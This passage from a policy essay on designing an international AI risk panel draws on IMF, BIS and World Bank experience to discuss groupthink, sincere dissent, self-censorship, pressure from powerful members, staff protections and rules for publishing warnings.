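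After the crisis, the BIS had a reputation for being right. Wolf (2008), in *Lessons to be learnt from the financial crisis*, summed up its last annual report under White as "We told you so". The BIS then developed an orthodoxy of its own. When Allen and colleagues surveyed central bankers and others who used BIS research, several said the research tended to be slanted towards the "house view", especially on monetary policy. The reviewers told the BIS to make its internal culture more open to challenge. An institution can be useful to the world because it thinks differently, and its own staff can still suffer from groupthink.

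### Making room for disagreement

The Advisory Group wanted the IMF to search for unlikely dangers separately from its regular reviews. It suggested either a permanent risk unit reporting to Management or temporary groups that could include outsiders. A permanent unit can build up expertise and keep a record of its past warnings, but after a few years its members may share the assumptions of the rest of the staff. Temporary groups bring in new people, but those people leave before anyone has to respond to them. The IMF already had something like this in 2006, when a team of its financial experts warned about American mortgages and nobody followed up.

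The BIS had the same trouble on a larger scale. A separate unit therefore needs the right to a written reply. If it warns about a model that the main team considers safe, the team should have to respond within, say, 30 days, and both documents should go to the member governments. The team doesn't have to agree with the warning, but it is responsible for answering it and can't simply ignore it.

Wider recruitment helps only if the new people make different mistakes. Suppose ten reviewers each have a 30 percent chance of missing a danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. If they all rely on the same test, that chance is 30 percent, and hiring an eleventh reviewer who trusts the test makes no difference. Adding one person whose method fails independently, also 30 percent of the time, cuts the chance to 9 percent. That assumes the others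 listen to the newcomer, which often didn't happen at the IMF. The Advisory Group recommended more economists with varied backgrounds and practical experience of policy. For an AI panel, this would mean recruiting from more universities and also hiring people who run power grids and hospital networks.

Some members of the group also wanted the flagship reports to include contrarian views. Publishing a minority view at least lets readers know there is a dispute, but the majority may put a vague dissent in an appendix and consider that enough. A useful minority view would include its own estimate of the risk and the evidence that would change that estimate, and the report's summary would mention the dissent. The group also saw advantages in merging the two flagship reports to give members one clear message, but recognised that this might reduce the diversity of views. A merged report in 2006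 might well have left out the more worrying of the two assessments.

An easier option is to appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the majority. Psychologists have compared this with real disagreement. In an experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), each participant discussed how much compensation to award in a case with what seemed to be three other people, whose arguments the experimenters had written in advance. Two of them agreed with the participant that the sum should be low. Depending on the version of the experiment, the third also agreed, argued sincerely for a high sum, or argued for a high sum because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments.

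Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly came up with more support for their original opinion, while those who had faced sincere dissent thought more widely. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, followed this up by counting and grading participants' solutions, and varied what participants knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion. Sincere dissent worked better than every version of the role, including one in which the advocate was known to believe the position. If this holds outside the laboratory, a manager who finds a real dissenter shouldn't appoint her devil's advocate, because colleagues may stop believing that she means her objections.

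In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth's explanation is that nobody can argue properly with someone who is pretending. She also says that a dissenter frees others to disagree even when the dissenter is wrong.

An experiment with 135 groups of three supports this. Each group had to choose the best of four job candidates, but each member had only some of the facts, and the best candidate looked good only when the members combined their facts. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever chose the best candidate. Groups that began by disagreeing did better, even when no member had favoured the best candidate, mainly because they discussed the facts more intensively. IMF departments were in a similar position, each knowing part of the story, which suggests that real disagreement can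 help with silos as well as groupthink.

Assigned criticism still has some uses. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) describes an experiment in which 25 groups did a complicated planning task. Some used a devil's advocate, and others used dialectical inquiry, in which people debate a plan and an alternative based on opposite assumptions. The devil's advocate groups produced better assumptions but took longer. Since both methods were artificial, the result doesn't challenge Nemeth's. It suggests a monitor could use assigned critics to check the assumptions in a draft, but should not count them as its dissenters.

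All these experiments were short, and the participants had no careers to protect or colleagues they had to keep working with. Sincere dissent may be less stimulating when the same person has made the same objection for five years.

### Who the AI experts are

An AI panel would recruit from a small field with close ties to the companies the panel judges. About 70 percent of new PhDs in AI went into industry in 2020, compared with about 20 percent in the early 2000s, according to *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023). Many academics also depend on companies for research money or access to computers. The UN AI panel's limit of two members per employer prevents one company from filling it. But the limit would still allow a panel of 40 people who all learned to judge safety at the same three companies and have since left.

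A good rule would limit the share of members with recent company ties, including former jobs and shareholdings, and reserve some seats for people from other safety fields. Aviation engineers, for instance, are used to asking how a system fails when two small faults occur together. Excluding everyone with company experience would be a mistake, because these people know how developers train and test models.

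AI at least has no single dominant model of risk like the one that misled the IMF. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on what the state of the art is. They compare two approaches. One breaks a scenario, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack, into steps and estimates the risk of each. The other uses Bayesian networks, diagrams of causes and probabilities that analysts update as evidence arrives. A monitor would do well to use both, but both often need experts to estimate numbers that nobody has measured. If the same experts supply those numbers, the two methods are not fully independent, and their results can share the same mistake.

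Experts who have to agree on a text may also leave out the most worrying part. Brysse, Oreskes, O'Reilly and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, compared past climate projections with later observations and found that scientists had more often understated the changes than exaggerated them. They called this "erring on the side of least drama" and traced it to scientific norms of restraint and scepticism, which make researchers demand more evidence for an alarming result than for a mild one. In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range made no allowance for ice sheets flowing faster in future, because the authors thought the science was too uncertain to give a number. They said so in the text, but many readers only remember the range. (Governments approve the panel's summaries,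 which can add to the caution.)

Climate scientists don't always understate. The same 2007 assessment said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, an error the panel had to admit in 2010.

Recent forecasts of AI progress were mostly too low too. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) checked 18 months of predictions against events. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world affairs, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

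Other evidence is less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for several tests were about right. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, forecasters expected a score of 40 percent, and the best result was 40.7 percent. But their forecasts were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking skills, the area where a monitor would most want to be right. Experts seem to be adjusting. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reported that by May 2026, both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have more impact than they had expected nine months earlier.

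In Todd's comparison, the leaders of AI companies gave some of the best forecasts of what AI would be able to do. They were only slightly too optimistic, despite having the largest financial interest, which counts against keeping the industry off the panel. They may still be poor judges of what could go wrong, and they have reasons not to talk about it. A panel could take their forecasts of capability seriously while getting its estimates of harm from others.

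### When the shared assumption is alarm

A panel could make the opposite mistake and agree too easily that AI is dangerous. People who worry about AI are more likely to spend their careers studying its risks and to apply for seats on such a panel. They may read every incident as confirmation and pay little attention to people who think the danger is manageable. Groupthink can lead to alarm as easily as to reassurance, and in both cases the group would have little dissent to censor.

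Famous experts have overestimated AI before. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped to create modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, reports that Hinton now admits he was wrong, and argues that AI has made such workers more productive without replacing them. Karpf (2026), in *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, accepts that today's AI is real but calls the predicted future "vaporware", the industry's term for products that never arrive. He complains that people use "AI" to mean spam filters, the most advanced systems and things that are still fictional, and that this benefits AI companies.

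Karpf is right that a warning should separate what a model has done from what someone expects its successor to do. His general dismissal of predictions is much harder to accept after the mathematics results. But even an accurate forecast of what AI can do doesn't show what harm will follow. Someone who had inferred from the test scores that there would be mass unemployment by now would have been badly wrong. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by this point.

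The BIS also shows how a monitor can recommend the wrong remedy for a danger it has correctly identified. After the crisis it urged central banks to raise interest rates, and the large ones declined, according to Central Banking's *BIS calls for monetary tightening not heeded by major central banks*. A Financial Times column, reprinted in The Irish Times as *Bank's policy proposals have serious flaws*, agreed that the BIS was entitled to warn but called the idea of withdrawing support in such a crisis "grotesque", because falling prices would make debts harder to repay. A panel with a good record on AI's capabilities could likewise give bad policy advice, and governments might trust it too much because of that record.

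False alarms about AI would do damage. A government might block a model that could have helped its hospitals find weaknesses in their networks, and companies would learn to expect criticism whatever their tests showed. If the alarm concerned a Chinese or American model, the other country could use it to justify trade restrictions. This harm is probably smaller than that of missing a catastrophe, which justifies warning when the probability of catastrophe is lower but doesn't justify exaggerating that probability.

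The remedies for groupthink should therefore guard against both understating and overstating the risks. The panel needs members who sincerely think the risks are overstated, because the experiments suggest that a worried colleague playing the sceptic would be a poor substitute. Members should record their estimates before they discuss a case, and outsiders should later check for dangers the panel missed and predicted dangers that never appeared. The panel should also publish its disagreements as numbers. If 30 members put the chance of a serious accident at 2 percent and 10 put it at 20 percent, the average is 6.5 percent, which none of them believes. Governments would learn more from both estimates and the reasons for the gap.

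## Writing a criticism of a powerful member: pressure, self-censorship and careers

An analyst who is sure enough of a danger to disagree with the member's own experts may still be afraid to put it in a draft. Several senior IMF staff told the IMF Independent Evaluation Office that strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career". They may have exaggerated, but people decide what to write based on what they expect to happen to them.

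### Pressure with and without a record

In the IMF's *Review of Institutional Safeguards* (2022), a group of staff distinguished argument from undue pressure. A government may give analysts new facts or dispute their interpretation of existing ones. It exerts undue pressure when it tries to change a report without a substantive reason, for instance by intimidating staff, lobbying their superiors or withholding information. Such pressure, unlike self-censorship, may leave an email or a witness for an investigator to find.

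Officials in some large advanced economies explicitly pressed IMF staff to tone down criticism, though American officials did not pressure the team that reviewed the United States before 2008. One staff member who had worked on a large country said it was hard to give the government a difficult message even when the team had the analysis to support it. Governments also sometimes asked the IMF to replace a mission chief or another team member.

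The evaluators found few such requests and thought some might have had good grounds, such as a mismatch of skills or personalities. But staff throughout the IMF knew about the requests. The evaluators wanted the IMF to explain such changes openly, because unexplained ones could discourage other staff from disagreeing with a government.

Counting incidents is a poor way to measure pressure. Suppose a government gets one mission chief removed, 50 colleagues hear about it, and each of them softens one passage a year. An investigator would find the removal but miss the 50 softened passages a year. A government that everyone already fears has no need to complain. So the lack of overt American pressure could mean that American officials tolerated criticism, or that staff never wrote anything that would have tested their tolerance.

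Staff's own accounts suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right. Many believed there were limits to how far they could criticize the largest shareholders, and expected Management to side with the government in a dispute. One said, "you're owned by these governments". Staff who covered countries with complex financial systems were uncomfortable raising difficult issues on their first mission. Staff changed jobs so often that many missions included people in that position.

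The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The Role of the IMF as Trusted Advisor* (2013) cites an earlier survey in which more than half of the staff working on advanced economies said that a desire to preserve the relationship had made their assessments too cautious. This is better evidence than most because the respondents were admitting their own fault and had no obvious reason to invent it. The survey doesn't show whether they softened an adjective or a whole finding.

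Staff also saw that nobody was penalized for a conventional view that turned out wrong. They said opinions tended to "gravitate toward the middle", and the IMF's advice became procyclical, meaning more optimistic in booms and more pessimistic in slumps. An institution that advises this way is least likely to warn of trouble during a boom, when a warning would be most useful.

### How much of the failure was political

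The evaluators concluded that political constraints were not a major factor in the IMF's performance before the crisis, "with the possible exception of self-censorship". Their Advisory Group gave politics more weight. Its members accepted that there was no evidence of direct American pressure on the review of the United States. But they said, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's summary of their views, that major countries had pressed the IMF over its reports on the world economy, its reviews of other countries and, in some cases, its reviews of themselves. They accepted that self-censorship had happened and thought this pressure could have contributed to it.

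The pressure over other countries' reviews is easy to overlook. A government may want the IMF to go easy on an ally or be hard on a rival, and the team that reviews that government's own economy might never hear of it. Most of the group had been senior officials in finance ministries or central banks, so they knew how governments deal with the IMF. But the summary gives no example of this pressure, so the claim is hard to assess.

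The evaluators were probably right about overt pressure. IMF staff repeatedly told the United States to cut its deficit, which they would hardly have done if they had been too frightened to criticize it at all. But self-censorship, the exception the evaluators allowed for, could have mattered a great deal if more than half of the people writing about rich countries were softening their criticism, even though few governments made threats. It would have mattered most where staff were already unsure of themselves, as they were about banks, because it takes little fear to silence an analyst who half believes the central bank knows better (the beginning of intellectual capture).

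In a survey for a 2009 evaluation of how the IMF dealt with its members, 86 percent of respondents from large emerging economies said that surveillance served the IMF's largest shareholders. National officials also complained of unequal treatment in interviews reported by the Independent Evaluation Office. They said that when a large rich country had the same weaknesses as a smaller one, the IMF assumed that the rich country's regulators would cope. They also resented a 2007 decision that directed more of the IMF's attention to exchange rates.

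The figure is weak evidence that reports were soft. It reflects the views of few governments, because there are only a handful of large emerging economies. The IMF could also have served its largest shareholders by being frank with them. A blunt report on American banks in 2006, for example, would have served the United States very well. An evaluation of the IMF's exchange rate advice to 30 economies found no clear-cut case of unequal treatment, although suspicion of it was strong.

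Staff were still uneasy in February 2022, when 1,599 of them, about 39 percent of the total, answered a survey for the IMF's safeguards review. Only 39 percent of respondents felt comfortable "speaking truth to power", while 38 percent did not and the rest were neutral. Eighteen percent said their work was not free of undue influence before it was finished. People with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. The survey also didn't ask where the influence came from, so some respondents may have meant pressure from a department head rather than a government. Devex's *Staffers complain of 'undue influence' as IMF pledges safeguards* quotes Kristalina Georgieva, the Managing Director, as saying, "There are instances of undue influence. They are rare, but they do happen." She added that staff sometimes mistake back-and-forth between parts of the institution for undue influence.

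### Looking for bias in the numbers

Economists have tried to detect political influence on the IMF without relying on admissions, by comparing its forecasts with what happened. If the IMF favours some countries, its forecasts for them should be too optimistic on average.

Dreher, Marchesi and Vreeland (2008), in *The political economy of IMF forecasts*, studied IMF forecasts for up to 157 countries between 1999 and 2005. They subtracted the actual result from the forecast that the IMF published each autumn for the following year, then tested whether the error was related to a country's economic size, its debts to the IMF, coming elections and several other factors. They measured friendship with the United States by the share of UN General Assembly votes in which a country agreed with it.

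They found that countries friendlier to the United States got more optimistic IMF forecasts. By one of their two methods, a country that voted with the United States half the time could expect a growth forecast about 0.7 percentage points higher, relative to the outcome, than one that did so a fifth of the time. For inflation, the effect appeared around elections. Kenya voted with the United States 21 percent of the time and held an election in 2002. The model predicted that the IMF would overstate Kenya's inflation that year by 2.7 percentage points. The IMF actually overstated it by 3 points, when inflation was only 2 percent. Poland, France and Romania, which voted with the United States more than half the time, got inflation forecasts that were too low before their elections.

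The results are less solid than these examples suggest. The model estimated that politics lowered the IMF's inflation forecast for France in 2001 by 1.8 points. Inflation there was 1.8% that year, so politics alone would have led the IMF to forecast no inflation. The actual forecast was 0.7 points too low. The study's other method estimated an effect of friendship with the United States on growth forecasts that was about nine times as large, but this effect reversed when the economists left out the countries with the riskiest debts. They also said that statistics couldn't show whether anyone had adjusted a forecast on purpose.

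Their null results are more relevant to how the IMF treats its strongest members. They expected bigger economies to get more optimistic forecasts, but found no consistent evidence of this. They also found no benefit for countries with a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. The study is therefore better evidence that the IMF favoured countries friendly to the United States than that it favoured large economies as such. However, one of the two methods compares each country only with itself over time, so it would miss any favour a country received every year.

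Earlier studies differ on whether the IMF's forecasts for rich countries are biased. The Heritage Foundation's *How Reliable Are IMF Economic Forecasts?* found no bias in those for industrial countries. A 2007 study by Aldenhoff, as summarised by Dreher and colleagues, found that forecasts of American growth were optimistic, and more so before elections. In Dreher and colleagues' own data, inflation forecasts for high-income countries were too low by an average of 0.24 points, and growth forecasts showed no significant bias.

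Even perfectly unbiased forecasts would not show that the IMF isn't soft on its largest members, because a forecast describes the most likely outcome and a warning concerns an unlikely one. Staff could have forecast American growth accurately in nine years out of ten and never mentioned the risk that materialised in the tenth. Testing for deference in warnings would require comparing how the reports cover similar risks in strong and weak countries, as Wagner did by hand for the IMF's evaluators.

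Dreher and colleagues were cautious about reform because they thought powerful countries might pay for an institution only if they had a chance to manipulate it, and that the alternative might be no institution at all. That argument is more plausible for an organisation that distributes loans than for one that only issues warnings. A state gains from loans to its friends, but if it can influence a monitor's findings, every other member has a reason to stop believing them, and the monitor soon becomes of little use even to that state.

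### The Doing Business rankings

The best-documented case of managers changing an assessment of a powerful member comes from the World Bank, the IMF's sister organisation, which lends for development. Its annual *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. According to the World Bank, staff reported irregularities in the data in June 2020. The Bank paused the next edition, later discontinued the series, and hired a law firm to investigate. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees for *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*.

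In 2017 the Bank was asking its members for more capital, and China's position in the negotiations was sensitive. China had ranked 78th in the previous edition, and its officials had several times told the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and other leaders that the ranking did not reflect China's reforms. In October the draft of the new edition put China 85th, because similar countries had improved faster.

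According to the investigators, managers then looked for ways to raise the ranking. Aides to Kim asked how China would rank if the team counted Hong Kong's data as China's, and it would have ranked 70th. Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled that out for political reasons. The next idea was to use only the better of the two Chinese cities in the survey, Beijing and Shanghai, but that would have helped other countries too. Finally, a few of the report's managers looked for entries that were open to reasonable question and that they could change with the "least damage" to other data. They changed three, including the credit China got for a law on secured loans. This raised China's score by almost a point and put it back in 78th place.

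A senior director told the investigators that Georgieva had thanked him for doing his "bit for multilateralism". The investigators also reported that Simeon Djankov, a founder of the report who was then advising her, had approved the changes in an email that began "Excellent work".

The investigators found other changes in the 2020 edition. The team raised Saudi Arabia's score to try to move it past Jordan to the top of the list of most improved countries. Saudi Arabia was buying advice from the Bank at the time, some of it on matters that the report measured. The team also withheld credit for three reforms in Azerbaijan, on Djankov's instructions, although its own check had confirmed most of the country's data. The investigators found no evidence that the Bank's Board or the president's office took part in the 2020 changes, which came after Kim left the Bank.

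The three people most closely involved all disputed at least part of this account. Georgieva told Devex that she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role (*The World Bank's Doing Business scandal*). By then she was leading the IMF, whose Board reviewed the matter in October 2021, decided that the evidence did not conclusively show she had played an improper role, and kept her in the job. Kim said his staff might have mistaken his wish to know China's ranking for an instruction to improve it, and the investigators found no proof that he had ordered an improper change. Djankov denied revising the 2018 report and said he didn't remember the email. The investigators did not believe him about his part in that report, because emails and building access records contradicted him. He defended the decision on Azerbaijan, whose government he suspected of influencing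 the people who supplied the data. He also said that two other officials had pushed to change Saudi Arabia's score, which they denied.

Nobody has shown that China threatened anyone. The investigators said that their findings did not imply improper conduct by Chinese or other officials, who often had a legitimate interest in their countries' rankings. Analysts received China's complaints as instructions from their own superiors, some of whom seem to have been guessing what the people above them wanted, so a rule against governments pressuring analysts would have prevented very little of this.

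The analysts knew that the changes were inappropriate, and the investigators asked why they had gone along with them. Those who worked on the 2018 edition thought they couldn't defy an order from the Bank's leadership without risking their jobs. Most of those interviewed said they had feared retaliation from Djankov. The fear was greatest among people on short-term contracts, because some of them would have lost the right to live in the United States if the Bank had not renewed their contracts. Permanent employees were afraid too, and several believed they had lost promotions or responsibilities for refusing to do what he wanted. The team complained to senior management only after he had left.

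Vague rules made it harder to refuse. Staff said a late change of method in the 2020 edition broke the Bank's policy, but none could produce a written rule against it. An analyst who can cite a written rule can refuse without accusing the boss of bad faith.

### When a warning pays

A simple model combines these incentives. Suppose an analyst thinks a danger has probability p of happening. If she warns and it happens, she gains B in reputation. If she warns and it doesn't happen, she loses F for raising a false alarm. In both cases she also loses D for offending the member. If she keeps quiet and the danger happens, she loses M for missing it.

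On average, warning brings her pB − (1 − p)F − D, and silence brings her −pM. Warning is the better choice when

p > (F + D) / (B + F + M).

The table sets B and F at 2 and varies the other two.

| Case | D | M | She warns if p is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak member, no penalty for a miss | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Powerful member, no penalty for a miss | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Very powerful member, no penalty for a miss | 2 | 0 | 1 |
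| Weak member, penalty for a miss | 0 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Powerful member, penalty for a miss | 1 | 4 | 0.375 |

In the third case, even an analyst certain of disaster would gain nothing by saying so. The IMF's reviews of its largest members before 2008 were probably close to the second or third case, because staff feared giving offence and saw no penalty for mistakes that followed the conventional view.

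A penalty for missed risks makes the analyst more willing to warn about every member, but it doesn't make her evenhanded. With or without it, a danger in the powerful country has to be one and a half times as likely as one in the weak country before she reports it. That ratio is (F + D)/F, which doesn't depend on M, and only a lower D brings the two standards closer together.

Delay makes an analyst less willing to warn. The member takes offence at once, but the danger may take years to appear, and by then she may have moved to another job. If she expects only half of the eventual praise or blame to reach her, B, F and M all halve while D stays the same. With D at 1 and no penalty for a miss, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 1. Rapid staff turnover, which the IMF's members complained about for other reasons, therefore discourages warnings.

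Unlikely disasters are the hardest to deal with this way. The penalty for missing a one-in-ten danger in the powerful country would have to be 26, or 13 times what the analyst gains from being right, before she would report it, and no reasonable employer would impose that. The employer could more practically reduce F by not treating her warning as a false alarm when she put the danger at one in ten and nothing happened.

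The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real values inside a monitoring body. The model treats a warning as either given or withheld, but most self-censorship consists of softening the wording. Many analysts would tell the truth even if it hurt them, and counting a bad conscience as part of M would not explain why. A warning that leads a government to prevent the harm will look like a false alarm afterwards. When everyone misses a danger, each person gets little blame, so M depends on what colleagues do. The model also takes the probability p as given, so it doesn't account for an analyst who puts it at 1 percent because she trusts the member's experts.

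### Protecting the people who write

A monitor needs to protect its analysts' promotion prospects as much as their employment, for example through a promotion panel that includes people from outside the analyst's department. The Doing Business case is a strong argument for using secure contracts to lower D. A monitor could hire analysts on non-renewable contracts of five or six years, with residence rights that don't depend on a manager. But permanent staff at the World Bank were afraid too, and the IMF's review listed long careers, hierarchy, visas and informal networks among the things that may make its staff fear reprisals. Someone who expects to spend 30 years at one institution has a lot to lose from a reputation for being difficult.

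Staff of international organisations also can't sue their employer in national courts, as most employees can, because these organisations are immune. An analyst whose manager punishes her can only use the organisation's own system. An outside panel led by Jens Weidmann, a former president of Germany's central bank, examined the IMF's system for the 2022 review and found it comparable to those elsewhere, but staff didn't trust it much. Every employee who told the panel they had reported pressure to alter their work said they had suffered retaliation. The IMF had held 16 inquiries into retaliation of all kinds since 2019, and none had found misconduct.

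The panel heard from people who chose to come forward, most of whom had been in disputes, so their experience may not be typical. All 16 complaints may have been weak, but an analyst deciding whether to speak up will notice that none has succeeded. An official at another organisation told the panel that such systems "can pass legal muster and look great on paper" and still fail if the culture keeps people from using them. Seven of the organisations the panel looked at offer temporary protection as soon as someone complains, before anyone has established the facts. This seems worth copying, because vindication two years later is of little use to someone who has already lost her job.

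Requiring written reasons for staff changes would cost almost nothing. If a government wants a reviewer replaced, the monitor could require the request in writing, send it to all the members, and keep the reviewer in place until the report is finished unless there is evidence of misconduct. The government would then have to explain itself to its peers, and the reviewer's colleagues would not have to guess why she had left. Governments would presumably start making such requests by telephone, so managers would have to write those down too. A manager who moves a reviewer without being asked would also have to give written reasons. The reasons would cause an incompetent reviewer some embarrassment, which the monitor could limit by letting her choose whether to share them beyond the members.

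A monitor can raise M by examining its misses. After a serious accident, outsiders would review the files to find out what each team had known and estimated, and who had cut what from the draft. The Advisory Group asked only that Management make sure staff don't see "getting along" with governments as the way to a better career. That would be progress, but it is hard to verify, whereas anyone can check whether the people who wrote the worst assessments were later promoted.

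If analysts are punished heavily for every danger they miss, they will protect themselves by warning about everything, and the monitor will produce the kind of unranked list that officials complained about before 2008. Judging them on a series of recorded probabilities would be fairer and more useful. If an analyst gives each of 20 dangers a 10 percent chance, about two should happen. If none happen, she is probably overestimating the risks, though even perfect estimates would produce that result 12 percent of the time if the dangers are unrelated. If six happen, she has underestimated them. Twenty serious AI dangers may take a long time to accumulate, so in the early years the monitor would have to score smaller predictions, such as whether the next model will pass a particular test.

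### Experts who work for someone else

Most of these protections assume that the monitor employs the analyst. But many AI experts would come on secondment, lent by their usual employer for a year or two before returning, or would sit on a part-time panel and keep their main job. In either case their outside employer decides on their next promotion, and the monitor can't make a company in San Francisco or a ministry in Beijing honor the protections it has promised them.

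An engineer at an AI company could lose money by being candid. If she holds 2 million dollars of her employer's shares and a warning would lower the price by 5 percent, she would lose 100,000 dollars even if nobody retaliates. A government scientist may have no shares, but she can lose her security clearance, and with it her career. Chinese experts would also run a greater risk than American ones, as Chinese employees who report dangers already do, so the same protection from the monitor would still leave them much more exposed.

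Some experts, such as an engineer from a rival company or an official from a rival state, may gain by criticizing a member. If offending the member benefits such an expert by 1 instead of harming her by 1, her threshold in the model falls to 0.25, half the threshold of someone with no stake. A panel that had American and Chinese experts judge models from each other's countries would get plenty of criticism, but neither government would believe it.

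The monitor should keep seconded experts away from findings about their own employer, its close rivals, and their own government's conduct. This would exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models. They could still explain how a test works, check facts and answer questions, as long as salaried staff decide how likely the danger is and write the passage. It would also help to limit secondees to, say, a quarter of the analysts, and to have none of them lead teams. The monitor should also pay secondees itself. Their right to return to their old job is harder to deal with, because few people would come without it, but it gives them a reason to please the employer they will return to.

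The body could also ban reviewers from working for any company they have reviewed for a year or two after they leave, and pay them during that time so that the ban doesn't deter good candidates. In a related complaint, IMF members said they were less willing to confide in the IMF because senior staff moved to the private sector.

Anonymity protects part-time experts better than most contracts can. If experts record their estimates before they discuss a case, the secretariat can publish the spread of estimates without names. An employer that doesn't know which of its employees put the risk at 30 percent can't punish that person. The protection is weaker when only two experts understand a certain kind of model, because others will guess who wrote a detailed objection. Anonymity also makes it easier to exaggerate a rival's faults, so the secretariat would need to keep the names on file and let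 an outside reviewer check, some years later, whose estimates were consistently wrong and whom the errors favoured.

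## Clearing and publishing the warning

A reviewer who has written a frank sentence about a powerful member still has to get it past her managers, the member's officials and the other governments. Suppose five of these people read the draft in turn, and each has a 20 percent chance of softening a particular passage. If nobody restores the original wording, the passage has only a 33 percent chance of surviving intact, even though each reader would usually leave it alone. A passage about an influential government would probably have a lower chance, because all five readers have the same reason to worry about it.

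### From the first draft to the Board

Before 2008, comments from other IMF departments often came too late to change a country team's mind, probably in part because of the order of the review process. By the time a banking specialist reads the draft report, the team has already told the government its main findings. Since the report must not surprise officials, adding a new warning also means reopening talks with the finance ministry. Adding a sentence to the list of risks is much easier. Specialists would have more influence if they wrote down the dangers they saw before the team began drafting, and if Management had to record why it dropped any of those dangers from the report.

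The evaluators also found that some missions' closing meetings had become negotiations over wording. Officials told the Independent Evaluation Office that the concluding statement was the only document that recorded the mission's views, which gave them good reason to bargain over it. The IMF now forbids staff to negotiate the text of the later staff report, but the concluding statement has usually set the main message by then.

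In this kind of bargaining, numbers are harder to soften than adjectives. An official can ask the team to change "serious" to "moderate" without giving a reason. But if the team has written that a large bank has a one-in-ten chance of failing, it can ask him which step of the calculation is wrong.

Officials found the pattern of the staff reports unhelpful. The reports listed a country's strengths first, which set the tone, and then its risks, without ranking them. Some officials said the domestic risks that the teams highlighted were obvious to everyone. The advice, such as to strengthen bank supervision, was often obvious too, and didn't explain how to do it. In an earlier survey, only a minority of officials thought the IMF was good at answering "what if?" questions or at telling them quickly what a change abroad would mean for them.

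A monitor could avoid the unranked list by limiting a report's summary to three risks, ordered by likelihood multiplied by damage. A 2 percent chance of losing 50 billion dollars (an expected loss of 1 billion) would then come before a 40 percent chance of losing 1 billion (an expected loss of 400 million). Most writers would probably put the second first because it is much more likely. The summary should still give both the likelihood and the damage, since a government may reasonably give a catastrophe more weight than its expected loss suggests.

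The Executive Board rarely fixed a weak report. Nearly all the officials interviewed said it added very little to the country reviews. Its comments came months after the mission had given the government its conclusions, and the chair's summing-up typically repeated the staff report in generic terms. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's Advisory Group agreed, although it noted that some directors had made perceptive points. It wanted the Board to structure its peer review more effectively. One improvement would be to ask directors beforehand how a crisis in the country under review would hurt the countries they represent. Members of the group recalled that missions to their own countries had rarely paid enough attention to problems that might spread from the advanced economies.

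A government can also weaken a warning by delaying the meeting. In 2007 the IMF adopted a decision requiring staff to say whether a member's exchange rate was "fundamentally misaligned". The United States had pushed for the decision, and China, the most likely target, opposed it. According to the journalist Paul Blustein's *A Flop and a Debacle* (2012), staff came close to applying the label to China in 2008. The Board normally completes a review of China every year, but it completed none between 2006 and July 2009, so the report that would have contained the finding never reached it. In June 2009 the IMF stopped requiring staff to use the term. A monitor can prevent this by sending the report to the other members after a set period, whether or not its board has met.

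### What a government can correct or delete

Once the Board has a staff report, the government may ask for changes before publication. The IMF's transparency policy allows corrections to factual errors, ambiguous wording and passages that misstate the officials' views. Deletions are harder to get. A government can ask the IMF to remove non-public material that is highly market-sensitive, mainly staff views on exchange rates, interest rates, the financial sector or the government's ability to pay its debts. It can also ask for the removal of details of a policy it has not yet announced, if disclosing them would seriously undermine the policy. Political embarrassment is not a valid reason for a deletion. If the deletions would make the text misleading, the Managing Director can recommend that the IMF not publish the report at all.

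These rules are sensible for ordinary reports, and governments let the IMF publish more than nine in ten of them. But the exception for market-sensitive material covers much of what a good warning about American banks would have contained in 2006. Other governments would have known about the warning because the directors would have seen the original report, but the version available to journalists, voters and the banks' customers might have omitted the most important paragraph.

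An AI body should not copy that exception. Almost any serious finding about a listed AI company could move its share price, so the company's government could nearly always claim that the finding was market-sensitive. A better ground for deleting a passage would be that it would help someone cause the harm it describes. The effect on the share price is a reason to publish quickly, because if officials in 190 governments know for a month that a company's main model has failed a safety test, some may be tempted to trade on it.

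The IMF's treaty also lets it publish against a member's wishes, with 70 percent of the votes, if conditions in the member's economy threaten a serious disequilibrium in international payments. The United States could not block such a vote alone. The IMF appears never to have used this power. Using it would require most of the other governments to vote publicly against a fellow member whose goodwill they would each expect to need later.

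Whether the body publishes by default therefore matters more than the size of the majority required. Under the IMF's rule, a member and its allies can block publication if they hold just over 30 percent of the votes. If the body published everything unless 70 percent voted against it, the same member would need more than twice as many votes, and governments that abstained would no longer be helping it.

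### Private warnings

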